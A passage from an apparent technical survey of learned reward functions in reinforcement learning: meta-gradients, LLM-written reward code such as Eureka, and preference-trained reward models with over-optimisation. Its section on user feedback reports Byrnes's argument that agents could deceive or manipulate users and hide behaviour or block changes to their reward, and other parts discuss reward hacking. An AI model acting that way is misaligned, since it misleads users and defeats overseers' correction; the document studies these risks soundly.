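A *meta-gradient* follows that effect through the update itself. Hu, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020), derive it for the case of a single update. Let θ be the weights of the policy and η the parameters of the learned reward. The agent collects a batch of states sᵢ and actions aᵢ, and changes its policy:

θ′ = θ + α Σᵢ gᵢGᵢ

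Here α is the learning rate and Gᵢ is the return that followed action aᵢ, measured in learned reward. The vector gᵢ is the gradient of log π(aᵢ|sᵢ), where π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability the policy gave to that action. Moving θ in the direction of gᵢ makes the action more likely.

The designer cares about J(θ′), the expected task return of the updated policy. The learned reward affects J only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

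dJ/dη = ∂J/∂θ′ × ∂θ′/∂η

The first factor is an ordinary policy gradient. The program estimates it by running the updated policy and recording the task's own reward. The second factor comes from differentiating the update. If the old weights θ count as fixed, η appears only in the returns Gᵢ, and so

∂θ′/∂η = α Σᵢ gᵢ ∂Gᵢ/∂η

Putting the two together gives

dJ/dη = α Σᵢ (∂J/∂θ′ · gᵢ) ∂Gᵢ/∂η

The product in brackets is positive if making action aᵢ more likely would raise the task return. The outer loop then increases the learned reward that follows the action. Otherwise, it reduces that reward.

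Suppose an agent chooses between button A, which gives a task reward of 1, and button B, which gives none. It picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 when θ is zero. The learned reward starts at zero for both buttons. A small increase in A's learned reward raises θ by 0.25α times that increase, on average, and raising θ increases the task return at a rate of 0.25. With α = 1, the meta-gradient is the product of these rates, 0.0625, for A's learned reward and −0.0625 for B's, so the outer loop raises the learned reward for A and lowers it for B.

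However, if the updated policy earns no task reward in any of its new episodes, the estimate of the first factor is zero and the learned reward does not change. So a meta-gradient does not by itself solve the problem of sparse reward, although it can amplify occasional successes.

To compute the meta-gradient, the program must store the batch used for the update, the old weights and the calculation that led from η to θ′, and then collect a second batch with the new policy. Over several updates in a row, the vectors gᵢ also depend on η, because earlier updates have changed the policy, and differentiating these vectors produces second derivatives. The full matrix of second derivatives for a network of 10,000 weights has 100 million entries. Software can multiply this matrix by a vector without writing it out, but it must still store the intermediate results of every update, so memory grows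 with the number of updates.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) applied meta-gradients to learned rewards and reported better results on most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks tested. The method learned a reward for one task during one lifetime and evaluated it by the return of single episodes.

### Rewards that carry knowledge between lifetimes

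In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) returned to the original problem of finding one reward that works for many new agents. Their reward network receives the agent's entire history, so it can reward the agent for visiting a room it has not yet seen and stop doing so later. The outer loop maximises task reward over the agent's whole lifetime. Differentiating through thousands of updates was infeasible, so they stopped after five and trained a second network to estimate the task reward from the rest of the lifetime.

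They tested the method in four small gridworlds, averaging over 30 runs. In one, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged agents to search until they found the goal and then to go straight back to it. These agents learned faster than agents trained on the task reward, with or without a bonus for rarely visited states. In another world, an agent had to fetch a key before it could open any of three boxes. Agents with only the task reward never learned to open one, while those with the learned reward explored almost as well as possible.

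The third world was a room with three objects, two of which had uncertain value. The learned reward led agents to try both of these and then return to the better one. In the fourth world, two objects swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise the agent's habitual choice a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent's policy easier to change.

These comparisons favour the learned reward because the baseline agents began with no knowledge from earlier lifetimes. Training the reward for the invisible-goal world took 200,000 outer updates, each using 64 parallel lifetimes and five policy updates of eight steps. That is about 512 million steps, enough for 25,600 full lifetimes. RL² is a fairer comparison because it uses the same kind of prior experience to train a policy that adapts to new tasks. It did better than the learned reward, mainly because its agents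 could already navigate at the start, although the two ended at a similar level.

The learned reward transferred better than the policies from RL² when the agent's actions changed. Zheng and colleagues swapped left with right and up with down. The RL² policies then performed badly, but new agents could still learn from the reward because it depended on where they went, not on which action took them there. A reward trained with a different learning algorithm also helped agents that used Q-learning.

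### Learned weights on hand-written terms

A designer often has a rough idea of what to reward but doesn't know how much to trust it. Hu and colleagues have the outer loop learn only the trust. The agent trains on

r + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where r is the task reward, f is a shaping term written by a person, and z is a learned weight that can vary with the state and action. If the term helps, z can grow. If it hurts, z can shrink to zero or turn negative.

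The first test was cartpole, in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The shaping term rewarded pushes that brought the pole closer to vertical. In the version with a fixed set of pushes, a standard algorithm levelled off at an average of about 170 steps over 20 runs without shaping, and reached nearly 200 with it. Adding the shaping term without learned weights also worked, so this result does not show that the weights need to be learned.

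Hu and colleagues then reversed the shaping term, so that the agent lost 0.1 whenever it brought the pole closer to vertical. Agents that received the term at full strength did badly throughout training. So did agents using the 2015 method for turning advice into potentials, the one whose proof had failed. Meta-gradients made the weights negative, which turned the penalty into a bonus. In the version with continuous pushes, these agents recovered to about 180 steps, close to the level of agents without shaping, and in the other version they did better than agents without shaping. A simpler variant, which feeds the weight into the policy as an input, reached only 130 steps in the continuous version. New agents trained with the finished weights learned faster and did better than agents without shaping.

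This harm is easy to repair because the reversed term contains the same information as the good one and only needs its sign changed. Hu and colleagues also tried shaping rewards drawn at random between −1 and 1. In the version with a fixed set of pushes, agents that learned to weight these rewards again beat agents that used them unweighted, but they reached only about 150 steps, compared with 170 for agents with no shaping.

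Agents performed better and learned faster with a single learned weight for all states than with separate weights when the added reward term helped in every state or hurt in every state. Separate weights did better only in a test where the term helped when the pole leaned right and hurt when it leaned left. On five simulated walking and swimming tasks, with ten runs each, Hu and colleagues added a term that discouraged strong joint movements. Learning the weights limited the harm from this term, most clearly for a one-legged hopper. But they compared their method only with other ways of using the term, not with an agent trained on the task reward alone.

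In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) let the outer loop adjust more. It learns an additional reward, the discount factor used in training, and separate weights for the task reward and the hand-written term. The outer objective favours a low discount factor, because a policy trained to look only a short way ahead can do well only if its rewards are prompt and useful. They tested the method on another version of cartpole, with a top score of 500, and on mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

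| How the agent used the hand-written term | Cartpole, helpful term | Cartpole, harmful term | Mountain car, helpful term | Mountain car, partly helpful term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned combination | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simply added to the task reward | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Used as a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On cartpole, the learned combination lost about 12 points when the term was good but avoided a loss of more than 460 when it was bad.

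The potentials gave odd results because most of the shaping terms rewarded particular actions. Suppose good actions have a potential of 1, bad actions have a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. An agent that always acts well then receives −0.01 at every step, while a bad action followed by a good one earns 0.99. This can discourage good behaviour, and a potential built from bad advice can encourage it for the same reason. The cartpole results are therefore not evidence against ordinary potentials, which depend only on states.

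Gupta and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged runner with a penalty for using its joints. With the usual penalty, all the methods learned. Across 15 trials with a penalty four times larger, only agents with a learned combination made progress. A designer who knew the penalty was too large could have reduced it by hand.

### Cheaper gradients

Differentiating through every update becomes impractical for long training runs. Gupta and colleagues avoid it by looking only at where training ends. Let Δ(θ, φ) be the expected update to policy weights θ when the reward has parameters φ. Once training has settled, Δ is zero. If φ changes slightly, θ must shift so that Δ stays at zero, which means that

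∂Δ/∂θ × dθ/dφ + ∂Δ/∂φ = 0

and therefore

dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ × ∂Δ/∂φ

For example, if the update were φ − 2θ, training would settle at θ = φ/2, and the formula would give the correct slope of 1/2 without a record of the training steps. For a network, ∂Δ/∂θ is a matrix of second derivatives. Gupta and colleagues approximate its inverse with the first few terms of a series, so computation and memory grow linearly with the number of weights. The formula assumes that training has reached a fixed point, but deep reinforcement learning often doesn't reach one.

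Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, avoid the matrix when computing the hypergradient, which is the gradient of the outer objective with the agent's response taken into account. They add a bonus for randomness to the inner objective, so the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the value of the action and τ sets the strength of the bonus. The effect of the reward parameters on the policy therefore follows from their effect on Q. Their effect on Q is a discounted sum, so the program can learn it as it would learn ordinary values, with the gradient of the reward in place of the reward.

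They prove that the number of samples needed to bring the outer gradient's average squared size down to ε grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the best earlier method. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many samples, rather than 1,000 times as many. The proof assumes, among other things, that the inner training problem lets gradient steps approach its optimum quickly. Some error remains if the policy network can't represent the ideal policy. The bound describes how the number of samples grows as ε shrinks, so it doesn't establish that the method needs few samples on any particular task.

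*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) avoids meta-gradients. It treats the reward network as an agent whose actions are the rewards it gives the learner, and judges it by how well the learner does. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train the network without differentiating through the learner's updates. The drawback is a second reinforcement learning problem with much longer delays, because a reward given early in training may improve the learner's performance only many updates later. The experiments used families of simulated robot-control tasks, with only sparse rewards available to the agents at test time.

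### Noise, short horizons and dependence on the learner

A meta-gradient is the product of two noisy estimates, one from the batch used for the update and one from the batch used to test the new policy. Zheng and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over 64 lifetimes at a time, which is easy in a gridworld but hard with physical robots.

Cutting the calculation short saves memory but biases the result. A calculation that covers only one update favours rewards that improve the next policy and ignores exploration whose benefits appear after 50 updates. In the gridworld with objects of uncertain value, an agent had to try an object that might turn out to be bad. Scoring rewards by the return of single episodes penalised such a trial, while scoring them by the estimated return over the rest of the agent's lifetime could encourage it. Zheng and colleagues found that the lifetime estimate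 helped in three of their four worlds, but it is learned and can be wrong.

The most obvious obstacle outside simulation is the amount of experience required. A robot taking 20 actions per second would need almost 300 days to collect the 512 million steps used to learn the reward for the invisible-goal world. This could be worthwhile if many later agents reused the reward, but a designer with a single task would usually do better to use the computation to train the agent or to try a few hand-designed rewards.

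It is also uncertain whether a learned reward can be reused, because the optimal reward problem defines the best reward for a particular learner. In the hungry-thirsty world, part of the reward compensated for the way Q-learning explored. A designer who changes the algorithm, the learning rate or the length of training may need to search again. Hand-tuned rewards can overfit to an algorithm in the same way. The rewards learned by Zheng and colleagues did transfer to a different algorithm, but only in a five-by-five room.

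### User feedback as the outer objective

All these methods require a task metric that a program can compute. David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that user feedback could replace this metric. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. A neural network would select and combine the measurements, and the user's reports of satisfaction would tune the network. In the terms of the optimal reward problem, the user's satisfaction is the fitness function, and the reward is built from the measurements.

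Silver and Sutton argue that learning the reward function in an outer loop would let people correct a bad reward step by step. If an agent set out to maximise paperclip production, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming those goals. They concede that it cannot guarantee perfect alignment.

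The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent trained to satisfy users can succeed by deceiving or manipulating them as well as by helping them. The outer loop would then reinforce whatever earns approval, including behaviour that the user would reject if they understood it. He also objects that step-by-step correction works only while people can see what is going wrong and can still intervene. A capable agent that expects a change to its reward to set back its current goals has a reason to hide its behaviour or prevent the change.

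The experiments with harmful shaping terms give Silver and Sutton limited support by showing that an outer loop can detect a bad reward and reverse its effect. But in those experiments a simulator computed the task metric, the agent could not tamper with it, and thousands of failed episodes did no damage. None of these conditions holds when the metric is a user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton also argue that acting in the physical world takes time, which naturally limits how fast an agent can improve. That would give people longer to notice visible faults, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's concern about an agent that conceals them. Byrnes regards the problem of finding a suitable reward as unsolved, but doesn't claim it is impossible. His own research looks for one in the innate drives that lead people to care about each other.

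## Reward functions written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models in the outer loop. A language model can write a reward function as an ordinary program from a description of the task, then revise it using statistics from training. Researchers still have to train an agent with each candidate reward function and choose among the candidates by score. These programs need not be differences of potentials, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

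### The Eureka loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the best-known system of this kind around OpenAI's GPT-4. The user supplies the code of a simulated environment, a short description of the task and a fitness function, which is the task metric written as a program. A script extracts the parts of the code that define the state and the actions, leaving out any existing reward. The search then repeats five steps:

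1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, each independently of the others. Every function returns a total and the separate values of its components, such as a term for distance and a term for speed.
2. Each function that runs without errors trains a policy in IsaacGym, a simulator that uses graphics processors to speed up learning by a factor of up to 1,000.
3. The fitness function scores the trained policies, and the reward behind the best policy survives.
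4. Software summarises that policy's training in text, listing the fitness score and the value of every component at several points along the way.
5. GPT-4 receives the surviving code and the summary, with instructions to write 16 improved versions.

Generating programs in batches of 16 protects the search against programs that crash. In every environment, at least one program in the first batch ran. The summary is useful because a low score alone doesn't show why a policy failed. For example, the component values might show that the agent collected plenty of reward for approaching an object but none for turning it.

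Ma and colleagues give an example in which a robot hand has to turn an object. GPT-4's first draft of the reward added the distance d between the object and the nearest fingertip, which rewarded the hand for staying away. A revision replaced this term with exp(−10d), which is highest at contact. Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but the penalty is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks as the object spins faster, the reverse of what a designer would normally want. The search selects reward code only by the score of the resulting policy, so such a mistake can remain as long as the score goes up.

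One search has five rounds and takes up to 80 training runs. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment to find better rewards, so each environment took up to 400 training runs and all 29 took up to 11,600. If each run took an hour on one machine, 400 runs would take almost 17 days.

### How strong the human rewards were

Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of the 29 tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. That figure appears to include ties, because Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on 24 tasks: all nine from IsaacGym and 15 of the 20 for a pair of robot hands. With a generated reward and a curriculum, a simulated five-fingered hand also learned to spin a pen rapidly, which no earlier method had achieved.

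The human rewards were serious attempts, written by the researchers who designed the tasks, and Ma and colleagues trained every policy with settings tuned for those rewards. But the researchers may have stopped once their rewards worked, while Eureka picked the best of up to 400 candidates using the same metric that later decided the comparison. Neither Ma and colleagues nor the later studies that repeat the comparison gave a human expert 400 training runs. The 83% result shows that a large automatic search can match or beat rewards that experts wrote for their own tasks, but not how the search would fare against an expert with the same computer time.

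### Text2Reward and DrEureka

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 a compact description of the environment, which an expert has written as Python classes. GPT-4 writes a reward program and, without a large search, revises it in response to error messages until it runs. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as or better than policies trained on expert-tuned rewards.

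If the robot still fails, a person watches a video of it and describes the problem in plain words, and GPT-4 revises the reward. On a cube-stacking task, this raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% in two rounds, but only when the original prompt included a worked example from another task. Xie and colleagues acted as the users themselves, looking at videos and learning curves but not code. This approach needs far fewer training runs than Eureka but more human attention.

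Xie and colleagues also transferred two policies to a real robot arm, one for picking up cubes and one for stacking them. The simulator had supplied the cubes' exact positions, but on the real arm the researchers had to estimate them with a depth camera and an image model.

*DrEureka* (2024), a follow-up to *Eureka*, deals more directly with transfer from simulation to the real world. The language model designs both the reward and the domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's physical properties, such as friction, so that the policy can cope with real conditions. The experiments compared the generated designs with two existing human ones. They also included a new task with no existing design, in which a four-legged robot balances and walks on a yoga ball.

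### Better searches with the same number of runs

Eureka starts each round from the best program of the previous round, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Two systems from 2026 use more of the history.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the candidates in a tree, where each program is a revision of its parent. To decide which program to revise next, the software starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

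q + λ(√(2 log(N + 1)/n) + v)

Here q reflects the scores achieved on that branch, scaled to between 0 and 1. N and n count the visits to the parent and the child, so rarely visited branches get a bonus. The term v comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. The weight λ falls during the search, so the search shifts from trying new branches to improving good ones. The model then receives one of five instructions: change the program's structure, change its weights, borrow components from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree, reason through the history of the branch, or write something unlike the existing programs.

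In *R²E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the five best reward programs found so far and prompt the language model to play three roles. The Explorer writes unusual rewards, the Guardian cautiously repairs the best program, and the Evolver combines two good programs. The first round has no roles. The Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none by the fifth.

Both studies allowed each automatic method 80 candidate reward functions per task in IsaacGym. They scaled the results so that 0 is the score from training on the task metric alone (the sparse baseline) and 1 is the score from training on the human-written reward.

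| Average score (sparse = 0, human = 1) | Eureka | RF-Agent | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, seven tasks | 2.00 | 2.68 | not tested |
| The same, without the cabinet task | 1.19 | 1.34 | not tested |
| Chang and colleagues, six tasks | 1.46 | 2.15 | 2.49 |
| The same, without the cabinet task | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.36 |

One weak human reward raises the averages considerably. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, the human reward scored 0.11 in Gao and colleagues' tests and the sparse reward scored 0.04. The scaling divides by the small difference between these two scores, so RF-Agent's score of 0.79 counts as almost 11 times human performance. Recalculating the averages from the published scores without this task leaves all three systems ahead of the human rewards and in the same order, but their lead is 13% to 36% instead of 46% to 168%.

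Gao and colleagues also tested ten harder tasks for two robot hands, with 512 candidates per method and a smaller language model, GPT-4o mini. On three tasks where the human rewards worked well (grasping and placing an object, unscrewing a bottle cap and stacking blocks), Eureka achieved less than half the human success rate, while RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded it. So Eureka's advantage over human rewards does not hold for every task and language model, even with more training runs than Ma and colleagues used.

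In both studies, the inventors of the winning method also ran the competing methods, and results vary a lot between studies. On a task where a hand turns a cube, RF-Agent scored 14.1 when its inventors tested it and 8.0 when Chang and colleagues tested it with a different language model. Generating more candidate reward functions helps, with diminishing returns. R²E's success rate on a pen-handling task was 39% after 16 candidates, 90% after 80 and 92% after 112. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes better use of training runs but still needs many.

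### Diagnosing failures from video

A success rate doesn't show how the robot succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) wanted a humanoid robot to walk up to a package and push it to a target with steady contact. Eureka found a reward that taught the robot to throw the package there instead.

RDA uses GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes reward functions with a component for each subtask. After training, it receives videos of each policy, scores every subtask between 0 and 1, and describes what went wrong. RDA selects the reward function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 then revises both the subtasks and the code.

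In one search, the robot learned to push the package with its torso. GPT-5 reported that the hands had no firm contact, and its revised reward multiplied the term for forward motion by a measure of contact with both hands. Pushing with the torso alone then earned no forward-motion reward. The robot had reached full success early in the search, but its rating for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the later rounds.

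Lee and colleagues gave Eureka the same language model and computing budget. A search used 20 candidates on the tabletop tasks and 40 on the humanoid tasks.

| Reward | Tabletop success (12 tasks) | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success (4 tasks) | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
| Human, dense | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |

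On the tabletop tasks, a reward for success alone reached 17%. GPT-4.1 rated alignment, meaning how well the robot followed the instruction, from videos. RDA had selected its rewards using GPT-5's judgements of videos, so the comparison is biased towards RDA if the two models make similar mistakes. The success rates don't have this problem because they come from the simulator, and on the humanoid tasks RDA's were no higher than Eureka's.

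Another experiment on two of the tasks gives better evidence that the videos help. Adding video analysis to a version of Eureka raised its success rate from 55% to 83% and alignment from 0.35 to 0.82.

### How generated rewards fail

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat reward writing as a debugging problem. They tested 13 environments. Nine were small grid worlds with sparse rewards, in which an agent may have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The other four were tasks for simulated robots, two that involved reaching for a target and two that involved learning to run or hop. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the rewards, and most results are averages over ten random seeds.

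An inspection of the failed rewards found two common faults. Wang and colleagues call the first *reward flooding*, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program gave 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding in about 5% of episodes. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle had circled for the same reason in 1998. The second fault was misreading the environment's interface, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions or using an undocumented variable. More rarely, the added rewards were too small to guide the agent.

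Their repair method starts with a trial run of 500 episodes and applies simple rules to the result. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the software warns of reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model receives the warning, the reward code, the measurements and a list of common mistakes, then rewrites the code. After up to three revisions, a fresh agent trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

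In one case, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Agents succeeded in 29% of trial episodes. Revisions removed the reward for holding the key, raised the one-off rewards and added rewards for exploring new parts of the grid. Trial success rose to 67% and then 78%. The final version replaced the exploration rewards with a penalty for standing still too long, and the fully trained agent succeeded 99% of the time.

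| Success rate | No shaping | One attempt | With repairs | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (key, door, goal) | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor (key hidden off a corridor) | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| LavaGap (avoid lava) | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms (find the goal) | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best without shaping. On three harder grid worlds, no method exceeded a success rate of 8%. The large gains came on tasks with clear intermediate steps, where the quality of any one generated reward depended largely on chance. On DoorKey, the success rates of ten agents trained on the same generated reward had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points across ten different generated rewards.

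It is less clear that the diagnosis caused the improvement. When Wang and colleagues supplied only the measurements, without the warnings or the list of common mistakes, success fell to 69% on DoorKey and 12% on KeyCorridor. Restoring only the list raised success to 88% and 71%. Much of the benefit therefore came from general advice that the model could have received from the start.

They tested this by giving the first attempt the same advice and a complete description of the interface. Misreadings of the interface then disappeared. Haiku's first attempts rose to 79% on DoorKey and 52% on KeyCorridor, and those of Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, to 91% and 84%. Repairs raised Opus 5 to almost 100% on both tasks but slightly lowered Haiku's result on KeyCorridor. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between repairs and first attempts was statistically significant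 after correction for multiple tests. A small Eureka-style search using Haiku, with the same number of model calls and training episodes, scored 4 points higher than the repair method on DoorKey and 15 points higher on KeyCorridor, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The warnings can also hurt performance. In a test with only three seeds, switching off the warning about reward hacking raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The tasks with running and hopping robots had no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking every time. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward. For the hopper, an agent trained on the simulator's default reward for the same total number of episodes reached a return of 882, compared with 525 for the repaired reward. A different set of rules for these robots stopped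 the false alarms but did not clearly improve performance.

### What people still supply

Eureka, RF-Agent and R²E need a hand-written score to select among candidate reward functions. Such a score is hard to write when it matters how the agent moves, as it did with the package.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to remove this requirement. Their system, LEARN-Opt, has a language model propose a metric from descriptions of the robot and the task, then write code that applies the metric to recorded movements and ranks the candidates. The system does this three times and picks the winner by a vote across the three rankings.

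In one comparison, LEARN-Opt and Eureka, which use a language model to write reward functions, each ran ten times on each of five tasks, with a small model and 40 candidates per run. When agents were trained with new random seeds, both systems' reward functions did worse on average than the simulator's default on all five tasks. The best of each system's ten reward functions beat the default on four tasks, though often by little. For a simulated four-legged "ant", the default led to a speed of 7.0. Eureka averaged 5.6 and reached 7.8 at best, while LEARN-Opt averaged 5.3 and reached 8.1.

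However, Cardenoso and Caarls used their own hand-written metrics to identify the best of the ten. A user without a metric could not choose this way and could expect only something closer to the average. When Cardenoso and Caarls also gave LEARN-Opt the hand-written metrics during the search, its average for the ant rose to 7.0, equal to the default. RDA also selects candidates without a hand-written score, but it relies on a model's judgement of videos, which can be wrong in other ways.

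People also have to supply the simulator, because training Eureka's 400 initially untrained policies on a physical robot would take far too long and could break it. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) avoids both reward design and reinforcement learning by having a language model rewrite the robot's control program after each attempt. The method succeeded every time on two simulated tasks and 91% of the time on a third, but it gives up the peak performance that large-scale training can reach.

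Someone has to decide which variables the reward program may use. Xie and colleagues relied on an expert's description of the environment, and Wang and colleagues wrote an interface that reports the agent's position and what it is carrying. Extra information can reduce success. When Wang and colleagues removed text messages about events such as opening a door, success on KeyCorridor rose from 55% to 87% over five seeds, possibly because the messages had led the model to write overly specific rewards. The score may need further variables. In NVIDIA's current version of Eureka, the score for the ant uses an internal quantity missing from the observations the language model receives, so whoever writes such a score has to know the simulator's code.

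NVIDIA researchers helped create Eureka, and the company has released a version for its current simulator, Isaac Lab. Lee and colleagues developed RDA at Meta. The involvement of these companies does not show that robotics teams routinely use generated rewards. Most published comparisons use benchmarks that already had a simulator, a list of variables and a way to measure success. A team starting on a new robot task would have to build all three.

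## Reward models trained on human and machine judgements

A search over reward functions needs a measure of success to choose between them, but nobody can write a program that measures some qualities, such as how helpful an answer is. A reward model can learn to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them.

### Turning comparisons into a score

The standard reward model gives every attempt a score r and predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores:

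P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any difference into a probability. Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 0.73 probability that a person will prefer A. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and equal scores would give 0.5. Adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Chess ratings work in a similar way, because the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

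Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to people's actual choices. The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. The adjustment to the two scores is proportional to 1 − P, so the less expected choice, B, changes them almost three times as much as A does.

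Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this formula to train agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. People compared video clips one or two seconds long. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps, so the network had to learn which steps made one clip better than another, and the agent received a reward at every step. While the agent trained on the current reward model, software picked pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour for a person to compare, and the reward model trained on all the choices collected so far.

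On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, most agents improved substantially, but the one playing Q*bert never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score because people favoured any progress towards passing another car, which in effect supplied a shaping reward. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

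The feedback was also cheap. People took three to five seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation. But people had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When all the comparisons were collected at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

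Learning from demonstrations is an older method. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, an algorithm observes an expert and looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour. This requires someone who can do the task, and nobody can demonstrate a backflip on a one-legged robot. A person who compares attempts only has to recognise a good one. Leike and colleagues add that demonstrations rarely lead to performance far above the human level, because the agent learns from what the person can do.

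By 2020, researchers were using reward models to train language models to summarise text, and in 2022 OpenAI used one to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows many kinds of instructions. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the developers first trained a language model to imitate answers written by people. They then used people's comparisons of answers to train a second language model, with an added output that gives each answer a single score. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the first model to write answers that the second scored highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

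### Reward modelling as a route to alignment

Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 that reward modelling could make agents act as their users intend, even when the agents become more capable than people. They assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that outcomes are often easier to judge than to produce.

Some outcomes are too long or technical for a person to judge alone, so Leike and colleagues suggested *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would need to judge whole novels. Other agents could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, so people could train the helpers with ordinary reward modelling. Leike and colleagues left open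 whether the helpers' mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

In a comment on *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018), a post announcing the proposal, Wei Dai objected that the proposal assumes the human's judgements are reliable. People's judgements may be sound only in familiar situations, and a capable agent could change the user's surroundings until those judgements no longer make sense. An agent that maximised the user's approval would then be following bad guidance. Jan Leike agreed that this was an important problem but considered it outside the scope of the proposal, which dealt with aligning one agent to one user. Dai replied that even that narrower goal is hard to define without deciding how to treat the user's errors.

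### Over-optimisation

A learned reward model has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because its scores are reliable mainly for attempts like those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from those attempts and towards whatever scores highly, including answers the model overrates. *Over-optimisation* happens when the score keeps rising but real quality falls. In an Atari example from Leike and colleagues, a new agent trained on a finished, fixed reward model, and its predicted score rose while its actual game score collapsed.

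Measuring this effect with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a small model and used the gold model to measure the real improvement. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

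They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* between the new policy and the original one. It is zero when both policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the software keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the divergence from the original policy, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

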